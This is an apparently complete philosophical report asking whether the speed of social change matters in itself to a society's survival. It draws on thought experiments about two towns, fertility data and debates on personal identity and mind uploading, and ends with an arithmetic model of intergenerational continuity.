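# Does the Speed of Social Change Matter in Itself to a Civilization's Survival?

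## The question and the different things speed can mean

Societies replace their customs, laws and kinds of work all the time, and sometimes they replace so much that people argue over whether the old society still exists. Philosophers, sociologists and historians have often suspected that the answer depends partly on how fast the change happens. This can mean that a society that changes too fast thereby stops being the same society. It can also mean, more modestly, that fast change does damage that slower change would have avoided.

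The town has 100 customs, such as a way of burying the dead, a Thursday market, a form of greeting and a harvest supper. The townspeople replace all of them with 100 others. In the slow version they replace one custom a year for a century. In the fast version they replace one every three or four days and finish within a year. Either way, the town ends with the same 100 new customs, and a visitor who didn't know its history could not tell from daily life how fast it had changed. Does the town lose something in the fast version that it keeps in the slow one?

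The slow town shares 99 customs with itself a year earlier, 75 with itself 25 years earlier, and none with itself a century earlier. The fast town passes through the same stages sooner. In this report, a direct connection is anything from the earlier town that survives in the later one, such as a practice, a memory or an institution. A chain of connections is a series of stages, each strongly connected to the next. Both towns have an unbroken chain, but no custom links either town's first stage directly to its last.

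If memories count, the fast town has more direct connections to its past than the slow town does when each finishes changing. Nearly every adult in the fast town remembers all 100 of the old customs and has practised them for years. In the slow town, the eighty-year-olds were born after 20 of the customs had already gone, and the small children have seen almost none of them. A century later, the fast town's advantage will be gone, because the people who remembered the old customs will have died.

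### Being the same and being similar

The question is about continuity, the relation between an earlier and a later society that makes the later one the earlier one's survival and not merely its replacement. Continuity differs from similarity. A coin worn smooth over fifty years is still the same coin, even though another coin fresh from the mint looks more like it did when it was new. Suppose strangers find a full description of the old town and rebuild it on another coast, with all 100 customs in place. Their town resembles the original far more closely than the slow town or the fast town now does, but it is a copy. The townspeople who gave up the harvest supper have a claim to be the original that the strangers lack.

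Some changes end the thing that undergoes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* describes Aristotle's view that a thing can change its accidental properties and remain itself, but losing an essential property destroys it, as when a house burns down and leaves ashes. Which properties are essential depends on the kind of thing it is. They are fairly easy to identify for a house but much harder for a town or a civilization, where the candidates include the people and their descendants, the institutions, the customs and the way each generation brings up the next. Some critics doubt that anyone can tell the loss of a culture from mere change in it. The political theorist Alan Patten tries to answer them in *Rethinking Culture*.

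### Two views, and speed as a clue

On the constitutive view, the speed of change is part of continuity itself, apart from any effects the speed has. Similarly, if the notes of a melody are played a month apart, or all at once, there is no melody, because timing is part of what a melody is. Someone who holds this view can grant that the people of the fast town are content, well informed and good at their new customs, and still think that the old town did not survive the year, or survived it less fully than it would have survived the same changes spread over a century.

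On the instrumental view, speed matters only through its effects, such as how much time people have to adapt, correct mistakes or consent. Driving fast in fog is dangerous because the driver needs distance in which to see and stop, and a car with better lights and brakes can safely go faster. The economic historian Karl Polanyi's worry that society can change faster than people can adjust is instrumental in this sense. So is a complaint by the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who says in the interview *acceleration and resonance* that social structures now change too fast for thorough analysis, understanding and planning. If people could analyse and plan more quickly, that complaint would weaken.

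In practice, the views differ on what could count as a remedy. An instrumentalist who objects to the fast town's year will drop the objection once the town gets the missing benefit another way, such as through better teaching or a properly run vote. A constitutivist would welcome these improvements but think the main loss remained.

Speed can also be evidence of what caused a change, and this is easy to confuse with both views. Armies, epidemics and decrees tend to change a place quickly, so fast change is often a sign of force or accident. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that conquest or disaster is the cause in 80 of every 100 towns that lose all their customs within a year, and in 20 of every 100 that lose them over a century. Someone who hears only that a town changed within a year has good reason to suspect conquest or disaster, but once they know that neither happened, they learn nothing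 more about the cause from the speed.

In real cases, the speed of a change is hard to separate from what the change brings. *Toward a Psychology of Social Change* (de la Sablonnière, 2017), a review of 325 articles, reports Fathali Moghaddam's argument that sudden contact between peoples has often ended in the extinction of cultures and languages, including those of Indigenous peoples. This is strong evidence that sudden contact is dangerous, but weaker evidence about speed itself, because the contact also brought powerful outsiders, who might have done the same harm if they had arrived more slowly.

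### Calendar speed, relative speed and step size

"Fast" has at least three meanings in these arguments. One is calendar speed, or how much changes per year. The decline in fertility is a good example because demographers can measure it. According to Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate*, the United Kingdom took 95 years to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three, and the United States took 82. China took 11 years, before its one-child policy began, and Iran took 10. By this measure, the decline was between nine and ten times as fast in Iran as in the United Kingdom.

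Relative speed is how much changes in the time some other process takes, such as raising a child or replacing a lost livelihood. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, the economists Giuliano and Nunn use 20-year generations to measure how much the climate varied between 500 and 1900, and they find that people value tradition more where successive generations of their ancestors faced similar conditions. Measured in 20-year generations, the British fertility decline took nearly five and the Iranian one took half of one. The same change can also be slow relative to one process and fast relative to another. If a mill lays off its workers over five years, they have ample time for a two-year apprenticeship but very little to bring up their children to a different trade.

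Rosa (2011) uses speed in the relative sense in *Terrorists and high-speed surfers*. He argues that change in family and work has sped up through three stages. In early modern society, change was slower than the succession of generations, so a son took over his father's occupation and passed it on. In what Rosa calls classical modernity, change kept pace with the generations, and people chose their own occupation, generally once. In late modernity, it is faster than the succession of generations, and people change jobs and often partners several times in one life. Zantvoort, summarising Rosa on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, puts the boundaries between the stages at roughly 1800 and 1970.

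Rosa concedes that measuring rates of social change "remains an unresolved challenge", since sociologists do not agree on which changes count as basic. He proposes measuring how long past experience stays a reliable guide to what to expect. He calls this span the present and believes it is shrinking. But if the fast town's people announce the year's timetable in advance and keep to it, a very quick change may hardly register by this measure, because their expectations remain reliable.

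Step size is how much changes at once, and the fast town's could be small or large. Its people might replace one custom every three or four days, or all 100 at midnight on New Year's Eve. The slow town might change 50 customs at once and the other 50 half a century later, and still average one a year. Speed and step size can therefore vary separately.

Some objections to fast change apply better to step size than to speed. De la Sablonnière quotes the psychologists Martin Pinquart and Rainer Silbereisen, who say that gradual change usually leaves old ways of thinking and behaving available, while abrupt change often blocks them at once. Someone who dislikes a new greeting can keep using the old one for years if the change is gradual, but perhaps not if a decree imposes it overnight. In that case, though, the decree is what blocks the old greeting, since a town could adopt 100 new customs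 overnight and leave everyone free to keep the old ones.

Observers may miss how far small steps lead. In *Beyond continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) describe the political economies of rich democracies as developing through "incremental but cumulatively transformative processes". In the introduction, they complain that other scholars tend to record such changes as minor adjustments that keep the existing system going.

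### Varying speed alone

The obvious way to choose between the constitutive and instrumental views is to vary speed, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. Philosophers use this method widely. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes it as changing one factor between two otherwise identical cases and showing that a moral difference appears. If the fast town seems to have survived less well than the slow town even when its people had the same understanding, choice and chance to reverse mistakes, that supports the constitutive view. If the difference disappears once those things are equal, that supports the instrumental view. The method can also test a single mechanism, such as time to learn, by comparing a fast town with superb teachers to a slow town with none.

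This comparison is difficult to carry out cleanly, partly because some of the "everything else" cannot stay fixed. When a change takes a century rather than a year, the people who start it are not the people who finish it. No single group in the slow town can live through or agree to the whole change, and the memories left at the end differ from those in the fast town. Waiting until everyone who took part in the fast town's change has died would even out the memories, but by then the fast town would have had decades to settle into its new customs, and the slow town would not.

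If the fast town's people also lived, learned and raised children a hundred times as quickly as anyone else, one year there would span as many generations as a century in the slow town. The towns' calendar speeds would still differ a hundredfold, but their relative speeds would be the same. A reader who no longer feels uneasy in this case was uneasy about relative speed.

History also has no pairs of societies that differ only in how fast they changed. Iran's fertility fell faster than Britain's, but it also fell later, and according to Our World in Data, countries that start such transitions later generally complete them faster. Women's schooling differed too, with the average for Iranian women rising from a third of a year in 1950 to nine years by 2020. Any later difference between the two societies could come from schooling, the date of the decline or many other factors. The fertility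 rate is also an imperfect measure of the speed of social change because it reflects births in a single year, so it can halve while existing families remain large.

Imagined cases avoid these problems, but readers bring their habitual suspicions to them. Someone who has learned from history that sudden change usually involves force may still suspect force in the town that changes quickly after being told there was none.

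It is also unclear how much a single pair of cases can prove. The philosopher James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin with one who finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. He argued that if the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself there, it does not matter in euthanasia either. *The Significance of Value Additivity* reports Shelly Kagan's reply that such arguments covertly assume value is additive, so that a factor contributes the same amount wherever it occurs. Factors often don't work that way. Keeling repeats John Horty's example in which heat and rain are each a reason to skip a run, but together are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear.

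A little notation shows what this means for speed. Let F be 1 if a change is fast and 0 if it is slow, let U be 1 if it is unchosen and 0 if it is deliberate, and write the loss of continuity as

loss = aF + bU + cFU.

Comparing a fast and a slow change that are both deliberate measures only a, the effect of speed on deliberate change. Comparing a fast and a slow change that are both unchosen measures a + c, where c is the additional effect of speed when people did not choose the change. If a is zero and c is large, speed has a large effect on unchosen changes and none on deliberate ones, so someone who looked only at deliberate changes would wrongly conclude that speed never matters. The comparison therefore has to be repeated with the other conditions varied.

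### Fast or slow, deliberate or unchosen

In this report, "deliberate" change is change that the people affected, or others answerable to them, decided on knowing what it involved. Change is "unchosen" if no one with authority to speak for the society decided on it, even if it is the sum of many private choices. Change decreed by a conqueror is unchosen, however carefully the conqueror planned it. Change can be deliberate or unchosen, and fast or slow, which gives four versions of the town.

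| | Deliberate | Unchosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | After long debate the townspeople vote to replace all 100 customs within a year, and do so. | A garrison arrives and bans the old customs within a year. |
| **Slow** | Each New Year the town meeting decides on one custom to replace. | Young people leave, shops close and families drop customs for reasons of their own, until after a century none are left. |

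In everyday talk about the dangers of speed, people tend to compare the garrison with the town meeting. These differ in both speed and consent, so the comparison cannot show which of the two matters. The fast vote, which has consent, and the slow drift, which lacks it, separate them. On a strict constitutive view that considers only calendar speed, the fast vote is the greater threat to continuity. Someone who cares only about consent would say the slow drift is.

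The existing typologies do not fit this grid well. De la Sablonnière sorts social contexts into stability, inertia, incremental change and dramatic change. She defines dramatic change as rapid change that breaks a society's structures and norms and alters or threatens its cultural identity. This definition suits her purpose of explaining distress, but it excludes the fast vote if it transforms the town without a rupture. She also cites the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who explicitly defined radical change by its nature and not its pace. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, distinguishes change that comes from inside a society from change that comes from outside, which is different from distinguishing deliberate from unchosen change. The slow drift, for example, comes almost wholly from inside, but nobody decided on it.

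Slow change that nobody chose is probably the most common kind in the human past. The world-history essay *Reflections* observes that farming, cities, states and class structures arose too gradually for most people to notice within a lifetime, and people can hardly choose a change they cannot see. Other changes are only partly chosen. Our World in Data quotes the economist Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility fell to 1.7 children per woman without coercion, after wide public discussion of what large families did to the lives of young women. In Sen's account, no authority ordered the fall. Each couple decided only about its own children, but did so during a public debate about the change their choices added up to.

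## Whether speed matters to the survival of one person

Philosophers have argued about speed most precisely in the case of replacing the matter in one person's body or brain. Here they can vary speed alone, which nobody could do with two towns. They can imagine surgeons swapping a patient's molecules for others of the same kind in a tenth of a second or over four months, and the resulting bodies can be exactly alike. Something similar happens to everyone, slowly and without anybody choosing it, as new molecules enter the body and old ones leave.

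Much of the debate is about egoistic concern, the direct interest people take in how their own lives will go. If a patient has no more reason to dread the later person's pains than a stranger's, the patient has lost what people want from survival, whatever the later person is called.

### Small pieces or low speed

The philosophers Peter Unger and Jeff McMahan both think that suddenly replacing all of someone's matter destroys the basis for egoistic concern, and that replacing it gradually need not. They disagree about what makes a replacement gradual. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, sets out both views in order to attack them. Unger, writing in 1990, thinks a person could survive the replacement of every molecule in a tenth of a second, provided the pieces were small enough. On this view, survival depends on the size of each piece, not on how fast the pieces are replaced.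 Labukt can establish only that Unger's limit on piece size is somewhere below 0.25%.

McMahan (2002) holds that speed itself matters. Since no single speed could plausibly mark the point where concern stops making sense, he proposes a "zone of indeterminacy", a range of speeds at which there is no fact of the matter about whether the patient should have egoistic concern for the person who comes out. At speeds below this range, concern makes sense and grows stronger as the speed falls. According to Labukt, replacing 1% twice a day for 50 days would fall in the zone. McMahan also gives some weight to the size of each step.

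His view is the closest in this debate to the constitutive view of a society's continuity. On his view, two patients could end with the same health and the same memories, yet one would have less reason to care about the life ahead only because that patient's process took less time.

### Labukt's argument against both

Labukt thinks that neither step size nor speed matters. By the claim about speed he means that slow replacement is as bad as fast, whereas most people who make it mean that fast replacement is as harmless as slow. His argument has four premises and a conclusion. In it, "replication" means building a perfect copy of a person from new matter.

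1. Replication undermines egoistic reasons.
2. If it does, so does replacing all of a person's molecules one by one, very fast.
3. If that does, so does replacing most of them very fast.
4. If that does, so does ordinary human metabolism.
5. Ordinary human metabolism therefore undermines egoistic reasons.

To support premise 1, Labukt imagines a truthful but nasty demon who will harmlessly scan someone tomorrow and build a replica on Mars. The demon will make one of the two as happy as possible and the other as miserable as possible, and the person must choose which one will be happy. Someone equally concerned for both could toss a coin, but Labukt expects people to see a clear reason to pick happiness for the original.

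Robert Nozick's answer is that a replica deserves full concern only when the original is gone, because only then is it the person's "closest continuer". Labukt replies by imagining another demon, whose scan will kill the original in about a week. The demon plans to torture the replica for a day two weeks from now, but offers to do it two days from now if he may also torture the original for a couple of hours immediately. On Nozick's view, the original has good reason to accept, because in two days the original will still be alive and the replica will not yet be the closest continuer. Labukt finds accepting absurd.

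In Labukt's cases, nobody asks for the replica. In Derek Parfit's teleporter story, the best-known of this kind, the traveller presses the button, and Labukt suspects that this choice makes people feel responsible for whoever appears on Mars. He removes the choice because nobody chooses their metabolism either. This matters for the towns too, because it suggests that consent can affect judgments about survival even in cases that aren't meant to test consent.

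Premise 2 is aimed at Unger. A patient lies under anaesthetic in bed A, next to a heap of organic matter in bed B and a tank of acid. In one procedure, the surgeons scan the patient, push the body into the acid and build a copy from the heap within a tenth of a second. In the other, they spend the same tenth of a second swapping every molecule in bed A for one from bed B, one at a time, and tip the old ones into the acid. It seems to Labukt that the choice makes no difference. The procedures differ in the size of the pieces replaced, which can vary continuously. The surgeons could, for instance, replace 99.9% of the body and then the last 0.1%. Labukt finds it hard to believe that some differences in size matter enormously to the patient and others not at all. He admits that he would still choose the molecule-by-molecule version, in case Unger is right.

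Labukt thinks nobody can reasonably reject Premise 3. If swapping all the molecules is bad, swapping a random 99.9% must be nearly as bad, because the last few can't account for all the damage. He guesses that egoistic reasons weaken in proportion to the matter lost, so that losing half the molecules is half as bad as losing all of them.

Premise 4 depends on how quickly bodies replace their matter. Most neurons last for most of a person's life, but their molecules are replaced much sooner. Biologists measure the rate of replacement by half-life, the time it takes for half of the original molecules to be replaced. Labukt cites studies of mice and rats that put the average half-life of brain proteins at around 10 days, and a study of human brain tissue that found a turnover of about 0.15% an hour, which gives a half-life of about 20 days. Brain lipids generally last longer. He concludes that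 the molecules relevant to egoistic concern have a half-life of a few months at most. After a year, about 6% of the original molecules remain if the half-life is three months, and about three in a million if it is 20 days.

Metabolism differs from the surgeons' work in more than speed, and Labukt considers the other differences first. Ordinary turnover goes on while people are awake, but it would be odd for someone's concern about next spring to depend on how much they expect to sleep before then. Metabolism also works through digestion, whereas the surgeons swap molecules directly. Labukt compares two patients who each have 90% of their molecules replaced over four months, one through a stomach tube and the other by direct swapping, and sees no reason to care more about either outcome. The remaining difference is speed. Compared with a 90% swap in a tenth of a second, the four-month swap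 strikes him as "a pointless prolongation".

If Labukt is right, people should have very little egoistic concern for what happens to them in a year, and practically none for what happens in ten. They may still exist then, but their reason for concern fades, much as Parfit thought it should fade with memories and other psychological connections. Labukt asks only that readers treat this conclusion as a serious possibility.

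Most readers will take the conclusion as proof that a premise is false. Labukt answers that intuitions about metabolism deserve little trust, because people are bad at judging the sum of tiny, imperceptible changes and tend to assume that whatever their bodies do is all right. He imagines humanoids whose bodies never replace their matter, and who discover a treatment that would give them a metabolism like ours and somewhat improve their health in old age. Their philosophers would probably worry about metabolism far more than ours do. This shows how much our calm depends on familiarity, though the humanoids' alarm could equally come from what they are used to.

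### The two infections

Labukt's most careful test of speed removes the surgeons altogether. Imagine an infection that speeds up molecular turnover in whatever tissue matters for egoistic concern and has no symptoms except a need for more food. In version A, the half-life falls to 10 days for 20 days. In version B, it falls to 2 days for 4 days. The share of original molecules left after a time *t* with a half-life *h* is

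share left = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*),

which gives (1/2)^(20/10) for A and (1/2)^(4/2) for B. Both are a quarter. B does in 4 days what A does in 20, and Labukt sees no reason for a patient with a long and happy life ahead to hope for A.

The two cases do not quite match, because the patient with version B returns to normal turnover on day 4 and keeps losing molecules. If the normal half-life is 20 days, about 14% of that patient's original molecules are left on day 20, against 25% for the patient with version A. By Labukt's own theory, a patient should therefore mildly prefer A, but because more of the original matter survives to a given date, not because the change is slower. The cases match if turnover in version B stops completely from day 4 to day 20. Both patients then have 25% of their original molecules on day 20 and equal shares on every later day.

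With that repair, it is hard to point to anything in the later life that the faster infection has damaged. But the two infections differ in speed by a factor of five, while four months is about a hundred million times as long as a tenth of a second. McMahan could agree that the difference between the infections doesn't matter and say that the important differences lie elsewhere on the scale. Labukt anticipates this reply and answers that no such difference seems to him to matter. That is a report of his intuition, and it gives McMahan no new reason to share it.

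Labukt's other objection is that any answer to "how fast is too fast?" would be arbitrary. A sharp cutoff is implausible. The zone of indeterminacy avoids that problem, but Labukt asks where the zone begins and ends, and he thinks no part of the scale is more significant than any other.

McMahan can fairly reply that a distinction can be real even if nobody can say exactly where its borderline cases begin. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, or even to be a borderline case, yet some men are bald and others have full heads of hair. Labukt's own theory also makes concern fall smoothly as matter is lost, with no special point along the way, and McMahan could let it fall smoothly as speed increases. It is harder for him to explain why concern should vary with speed at all.

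The width of the zone is also a problem. If it is narrow, small differences in speed have huge consequences, and if it is wide, ordinary metabolism may fall inside it or close to it. McMahan's borderline case replaces 2% of the brain a day. Labukt's figure for human brain proteins, 0.15% an hour, comes to 3.6% a day, so on that measure part of an ordinary brain is replaced faster than in the case McMahan finds doubtful. He doesn't have to conclude that people fade away within months, because metabolism replaces matter molecule by molecule while his example does so in steps of 1%, and because proteins make up only about half of the brain's solid matter. But then step size has to explain much of why metabolism is harmless, which brings his view closer to Unger's.

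### Speeding up an upload

In the parallel debate about uploading, the imagined transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer, most arguments instead support accepting fast change. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supposes that engineers replace the brain of a man called Dave with silicon circuits that do the same job, 1% a month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one of these replacements ends Dave. If none does, each stage is the same person as the one before, so the last is the same person as the first, which means Dave survives.

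Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives it over years, it is hard to see why he shouldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the engineers replace everything at once. To make the best case, Chalmers keeps Dave conscious throughout. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next, so a single stream of consciousness runs from start to finish. Chalmers takes this to be very strong grounds for saying that the same person is still there.

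He concedes that the argument weakens at high speeds, when the engineers replace large parts of the brain between one moment and the next. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that replacing all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 every second. If, for illustration, a moment of experience lasts a tenth of a second, the 100-day upload changes about one neuron in 86 million per moment. An upload that takes a minute changes one in 600 per moment, and one that takes a second changes a tenth of the brain. The threat to the stream of experience depends on how much of the brain changes per moment, so the speed that matters is relative.

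Someone who thinks that instant uploading kills has another answer to Chalmers, which Chalmers regards as the best one available. On this answer, the stages in which the brain is partly replaced are essential to the person's survival, and an instant upload has no such stages. The answer doesn't require any particular amount of time between stages, so the engineers could run through all of them in a second.

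Wiley and Koene, both advocates of uploading, argue against the preference for gradual replacement. Their opponent thinks Dave would survive a gradual upload but die in "scan-and-copy", in which technicians freeze and scan his brain and build an artificial one from the data. Wiley and Koene assume that both methods produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. They then introduce an intermediate case, instant replacement, in which tiny devices take over from all the neurons at once. They say this differs from scan-and-copy only in the distance between each neuron and its replacement. Even in instant replacement, each device sits some 10 to 100 microns from its neuron, and they see no reason why microns should be safe and metres fatal. They suspect that creatures of a very different size would draw the line somewhere else.

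Slow and instant replacement differ only in rate, and Wiley and Koene's argument here is close to Labukt's. If rate mattered to identity, Dave's identity would either fail abruptly at some rate or blend gradually into somebody else's, and they can make sense of neither. They also argue from simplicity that a link between identity and rate would be an extra fact about the world that no measurement could detect.

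They deny that they have merely rediscovered the old puzzle of the heap of sand. In that puzzle, they reply, everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas people dispute whether a slow upload differs from an instant one. That is a fair reply to anyone who simply assumes the difference, but less so to someone who finds it obvious that an instant replacement destroys a person and ordinary life does not.

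Wiley and Koene recommend saying that people survive every version. Their argument doesn't require this, as they acknowledge, because it shows at most that all versions should be judged alike. Labukt also judges slow and fast replacement alike, but he concludes that both are bad. Someone convinced that speed is irrelevant to the two towns would likewise have to choose between saying that the fast town survived its year and saying that the slow town did not survive its century.

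In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber defends the preference for gradual uploading, but he does not treat speed as fundamental. He argues that a car, for example, stays the same car if it gets a few new parts at each service. If mechanics throw out all the old parts in one day and assemble the same model from new ones, the result is a different car. Weber calls the rate of replacement a "surface indicator" of something deeper, immanent causation, in which an object's earlier state causes its own later state. A car is red today largely because it was red yesterday. Replacing all the parts at once leaves nothing of the earlier car to cause the later one's state.

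Weber adds that new parts don't stay new. After some time at work in the object they become incorporated and count as old parts, able to carry it forward and take in further new ones. His toy model has an object of 100 parts in which each new part needs three units of time to become an old one. After ten units, replacing one part per unit leaves 97 old parts and 3 new ones. Replacing five per unit leaves 85 old parts, and replacing ten leaves 70, though by then every original part has gone. In general, if *r* is the number of parts replaced per unit of time and *k* the time a part takes to settle in, then once the process is under way

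old parts = 100 − *rk*.

Doubling the rate of change does no harm if new parts settle in twice as fast. The model therefore depends on the speed of change relative to the speed of settling in, not on calendar speed. Weber also requires each step to be small.

The weak point is the settling-in time. If a silicon neuron does the old neuron's job perfectly from the start, Wiley and Koene can ask what waiting three units of time adds besides a longer history. Weber answers that the new neuron becomes part of the brain by taking part in its working. This plausibly takes some time, but there is no reason to expect it to take long, and an hour-long upload might give every silicon neuron as much settling-in time as a year-long one.

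Conscious Entities' *Mind Uploading*, a blog post on Wiley and Koene's article, offers a different explanation that doesn't involve speed. In a gradual upload, new neurons join a process that is already running, while scan-and-copy stops the process and starts another, like a new run of the same computer game. The post then raises a difficulty for its own suggestion. Someone whose brain froze and stopped in an accident would surely be the same person after doctors revived them.

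Weber, Chalmers and Labukt would all pick the more gradual procedure if they had to undergo one, whatever their theories. This preference doesn't show that gradualness matters in itself. A patient who isn't sure which theory is true does best to choose the gradual procedure if it has no disadvantages, because it saves them on some theories and harms them on none of those discussed here. If waiting does have disadvantages, this reasoning no longer settles which procedure to choose.

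### From a person to a society

Arguments with the same structure apply to a society. Anyone who thinks that the slow town survived its century can imagine the same changes over 50 years, then ten, then one, then a single night, and ask at what speed the town would no longer survive. They will have to accept a cutoff, a range of speeds where survival is indeterminate, or a gradual decline, or else find something that usually varies with speed and matters more, as Weber does. Choice is separate from speed for a person, as it was for the towns, so a patient who wants the change to be gradual and also wants to agree to each step is asking for two different things.

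Indeterminacy is easier to accept for a society than for a person. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, describes Parfit's view that a nation's survival just consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities, and that when these hold only partly there may be no answer to whether the nation still exists. Weir thinks it plausible that there is no definite answer to whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Few people can think this way about themselves. Before an operation that will replace half their brain, they expect that either they or somebody else will wake up afterwards. Weber suggests that this is because people imagine their own survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine having a borderline case of an experience. Nobody can imagine a town's survival from the inside, so the most intuitive objection to McMahan's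 zone has little force for towns.

A society also lacks the single stream of consciousness on which Chalmers's best argument for fast uploading relies. Everyone in the fast town has an unbroken stream of experience through the year, but they would also have one if the town broke up and they moved away, so we cannot infer from those streams that the town survived. A town has nothing like a moment of experience to determine how much change at once is too much. We could measure its change against many processes, and none is the obvious choice.

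## How much a society can change in a generation and still be linked to its past

The succession of generations is the strongest candidate for a process against which to measure a society's change. A society outlives its members only because children take over much of what older people were already doing. If one generation takes over almost nothing, its members may be prosperous and content, but it is hard to say what makes theirs the old society. This suggests a limit on how much a society can change in a generation and still survive, and therefore a limit on speed. It is probably the best argument for the constitutive view, because the limit would hold however well people coped with the change.

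### Parfit's connections and chains

The argument adapts an account of what makes someone the same person over time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts from John Locke's suggestion that memory does this. Taken literally, the idea implies that nobody can forget anything they once did, but Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. He therefore widens it, counting a direct connection whenever someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief, desire or character trait. Someone may have several thousand direct connections with who they were yesterday.

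Parfit calls a person today and a person yesterday strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct psychological connections as nearly all actual people have from one day to the next. He concedes that nobody can say precisely how many connections are enough, and claims only that half is enough.

Parfit was strongly connected to himself on the previous day, and on that day to himself the day before, but he had few memories of any given day twenty years earlier. Identity can last even when strong connections don't. If Bertie was Russell, and Russell wrote *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie wrote it. Parfit therefore requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections, which he calls psychological continuity. His criterion of identity also requires that the chain have the right kind of cause and that it not branch, as it would if two later people both continued the same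 life.

Parfit explains in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that a chain defined in this way is broken unless every link is strong enough. Connections, however, can be stronger or weaker, and in ordinary lives they weaken with the years.

Applying this to customs extends his account, which is about persons, though he thinks most people already take a similar view of nations. He also quotes David Hume, who could not compare the soul "more properly to anything than to a republic". The extension reverses Hume's comparison by likening a society to a person. It replaces memories and intentions with practices, and the day with a longer period.

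Parfit's "half" also needs translating. He means half the usual number of connections, so if societies usually keep 90 of every 100 practices over a generation, a society would have to keep at least 45. This makes the standard depend on what other societies do. If most of them began to keep only 60, the threshold would fall to 30, and a town that kept 35 would pass, although it would have failed before. Requiring half of all practices avoids this and simplifies the arithmetic.

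### The arithmetic of a generation

Suppose that a society replaces a fixed share *r* of its practices each year, and that new practices are as likely to go as old ones. After *n* years, the share of its original practices that it still has is

share kept = (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If a link in the chain lasts *T* years and must keep at least half, then (1 − *r*)^*T* must be at least 1/2, which means that

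*r* can be at most 1 − (1/2)^(1/*T*).

For a 25-year link, the limit is about 2.7% a year. For a link of one year, it is 50%.

| Length of a link | Largest yearly loss that keeps the chain whole | Original practices left after a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | practically none |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 25 years | 2.7% | 6% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 50% |

Every society in the table has an unbroken chain by its own standard. The one with 25-year links keeps half of its practices at each link, so a sixteenth of the original practices remain after a century. At the same rate per link, the one with one-year links will on average have only one of its first 100 practices left within seven years.

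The two towns lose a fixed number of customs a year rather than a fixed share, but the same test applies. Over any 25 years, the slow town keeps 75 of its 100 customs, which is more than half. The fast town keeps none over the 25 years that include its year of change, so its chain breaks. But if the links are six months long, the fast town passes too, because it replaces 50 customs and keeps 50 in each half of that year. A defender of the limit must therefore insist on long links to say that the slow town survived and the fast town did not.

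### Speeding everything up together

Now let everything, from childhood to changes of custom, run ten times as fast. A generation lasts two and a half years, and a society at the limit loses about 24% of its practices a year instead of 2.7%. It still keeps exactly half in a generation. In general, if everything runs *k* times as fast, the share kept each year falls to (1 − *r*)^*k* and a generation shortens to *T*/*k* years, so that

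share kept in a generation = ((1 − *r*)^*k*)^(*T*/*k*) = (1 − *r*)^*T*.

The *k* cancels, so the limit is a limit on relative speed, and calendar speed plays no part in it.

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction for single lives. Cody Gilmore describes David Lewis's contrast between external time, which is time itself, and personal time, which is roughly what a time traveller's wristwatch measures. He also reports Roy Sorensen's argument that how bad death is, or how good immortality would be, depends on how a life is arranged in personal time. Counting generations could give a society a similar measure.

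To find out which process matters, we have to change one at a time, because speeding them all up together leaves their relative speeds the same. Suppose that people in a town live four times as long and have their children at 100 instead of 25, while customs still change at 2.7% a year. Only 6% of customs then last a generation, so the link between generations breaks. But at any given date, far more people remember the old customs than in a town with ordinary lives. It would be strange if longer lives alone made a town less likely to survive.

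A defender could reply by counting memories as well as practices, as Parfit does for persons, but this also helps the fast town. Twenty-five years after its year of change, nobody there keeps the old customs, but everyone over about 35 remembers them. If remembering a custom counts for as much as keeping it, the fast town has retained 100 of its 200 connections, exactly half. If memories count for less, it falls below half and fails. The account of chains gives no way to decide how much a remembered harvest supper should count compared with an actual one.

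### Whether the limit is about speed at all

By the test of remedies, the limit is part of the constitutive view. If a generation keeps only 30 of the town's 100 customs, better teaching of the new customs, longer notice or a unanimous vote won't raise the number to 50. On the argument from generations, a broken link is itself part of the society's failure to survive, so the damage doesn't depend on some further harm that good planning could prevent.

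The argument nevertheless depends less on speed than it first seems to. A town that replaces 45 of its 100 customs in a single night every 25 years keeps 55 over any 25 years, and so does a town that spreads the same 45 replacements evenly over the period. Both therefore stay linked to their past. The limit sets a minimum on how much two generations must share, however abruptly the customs change between them.

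The speed of change relative to upbringing is another way of stating how much two generations have in common. If a town loses half of its practices in the time it takes to bring up a child, for example, the child's generation shares the other half with its parents. Once that overlap is fixed, speed adds nothing further. This argument therefore does not support the strong constitutive view, on which two societies could match in every overlap and still differ in survival because one changed faster. An instrumentalist could even accept the limit on change, and say that speed matters because changing too fast leaves the generations with too little in common.

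That concession would weaken the instrumentalist's position, though. Most instrumental worries about speed disappear if people have enough help, but this one disappears only if the town keeps more of its old practices or spreads the change over more generations.

### Why a generation, and why half

Parfit's choice of a day does little harm when we judge persons, because hardly anybody's life comes near the limit, and links of an hour or a week would nearly always give the same verdict. But the verdict on the fast town depends on the length chosen, so anyone who defends the limit needs a reason to prefer 25 years to six months.

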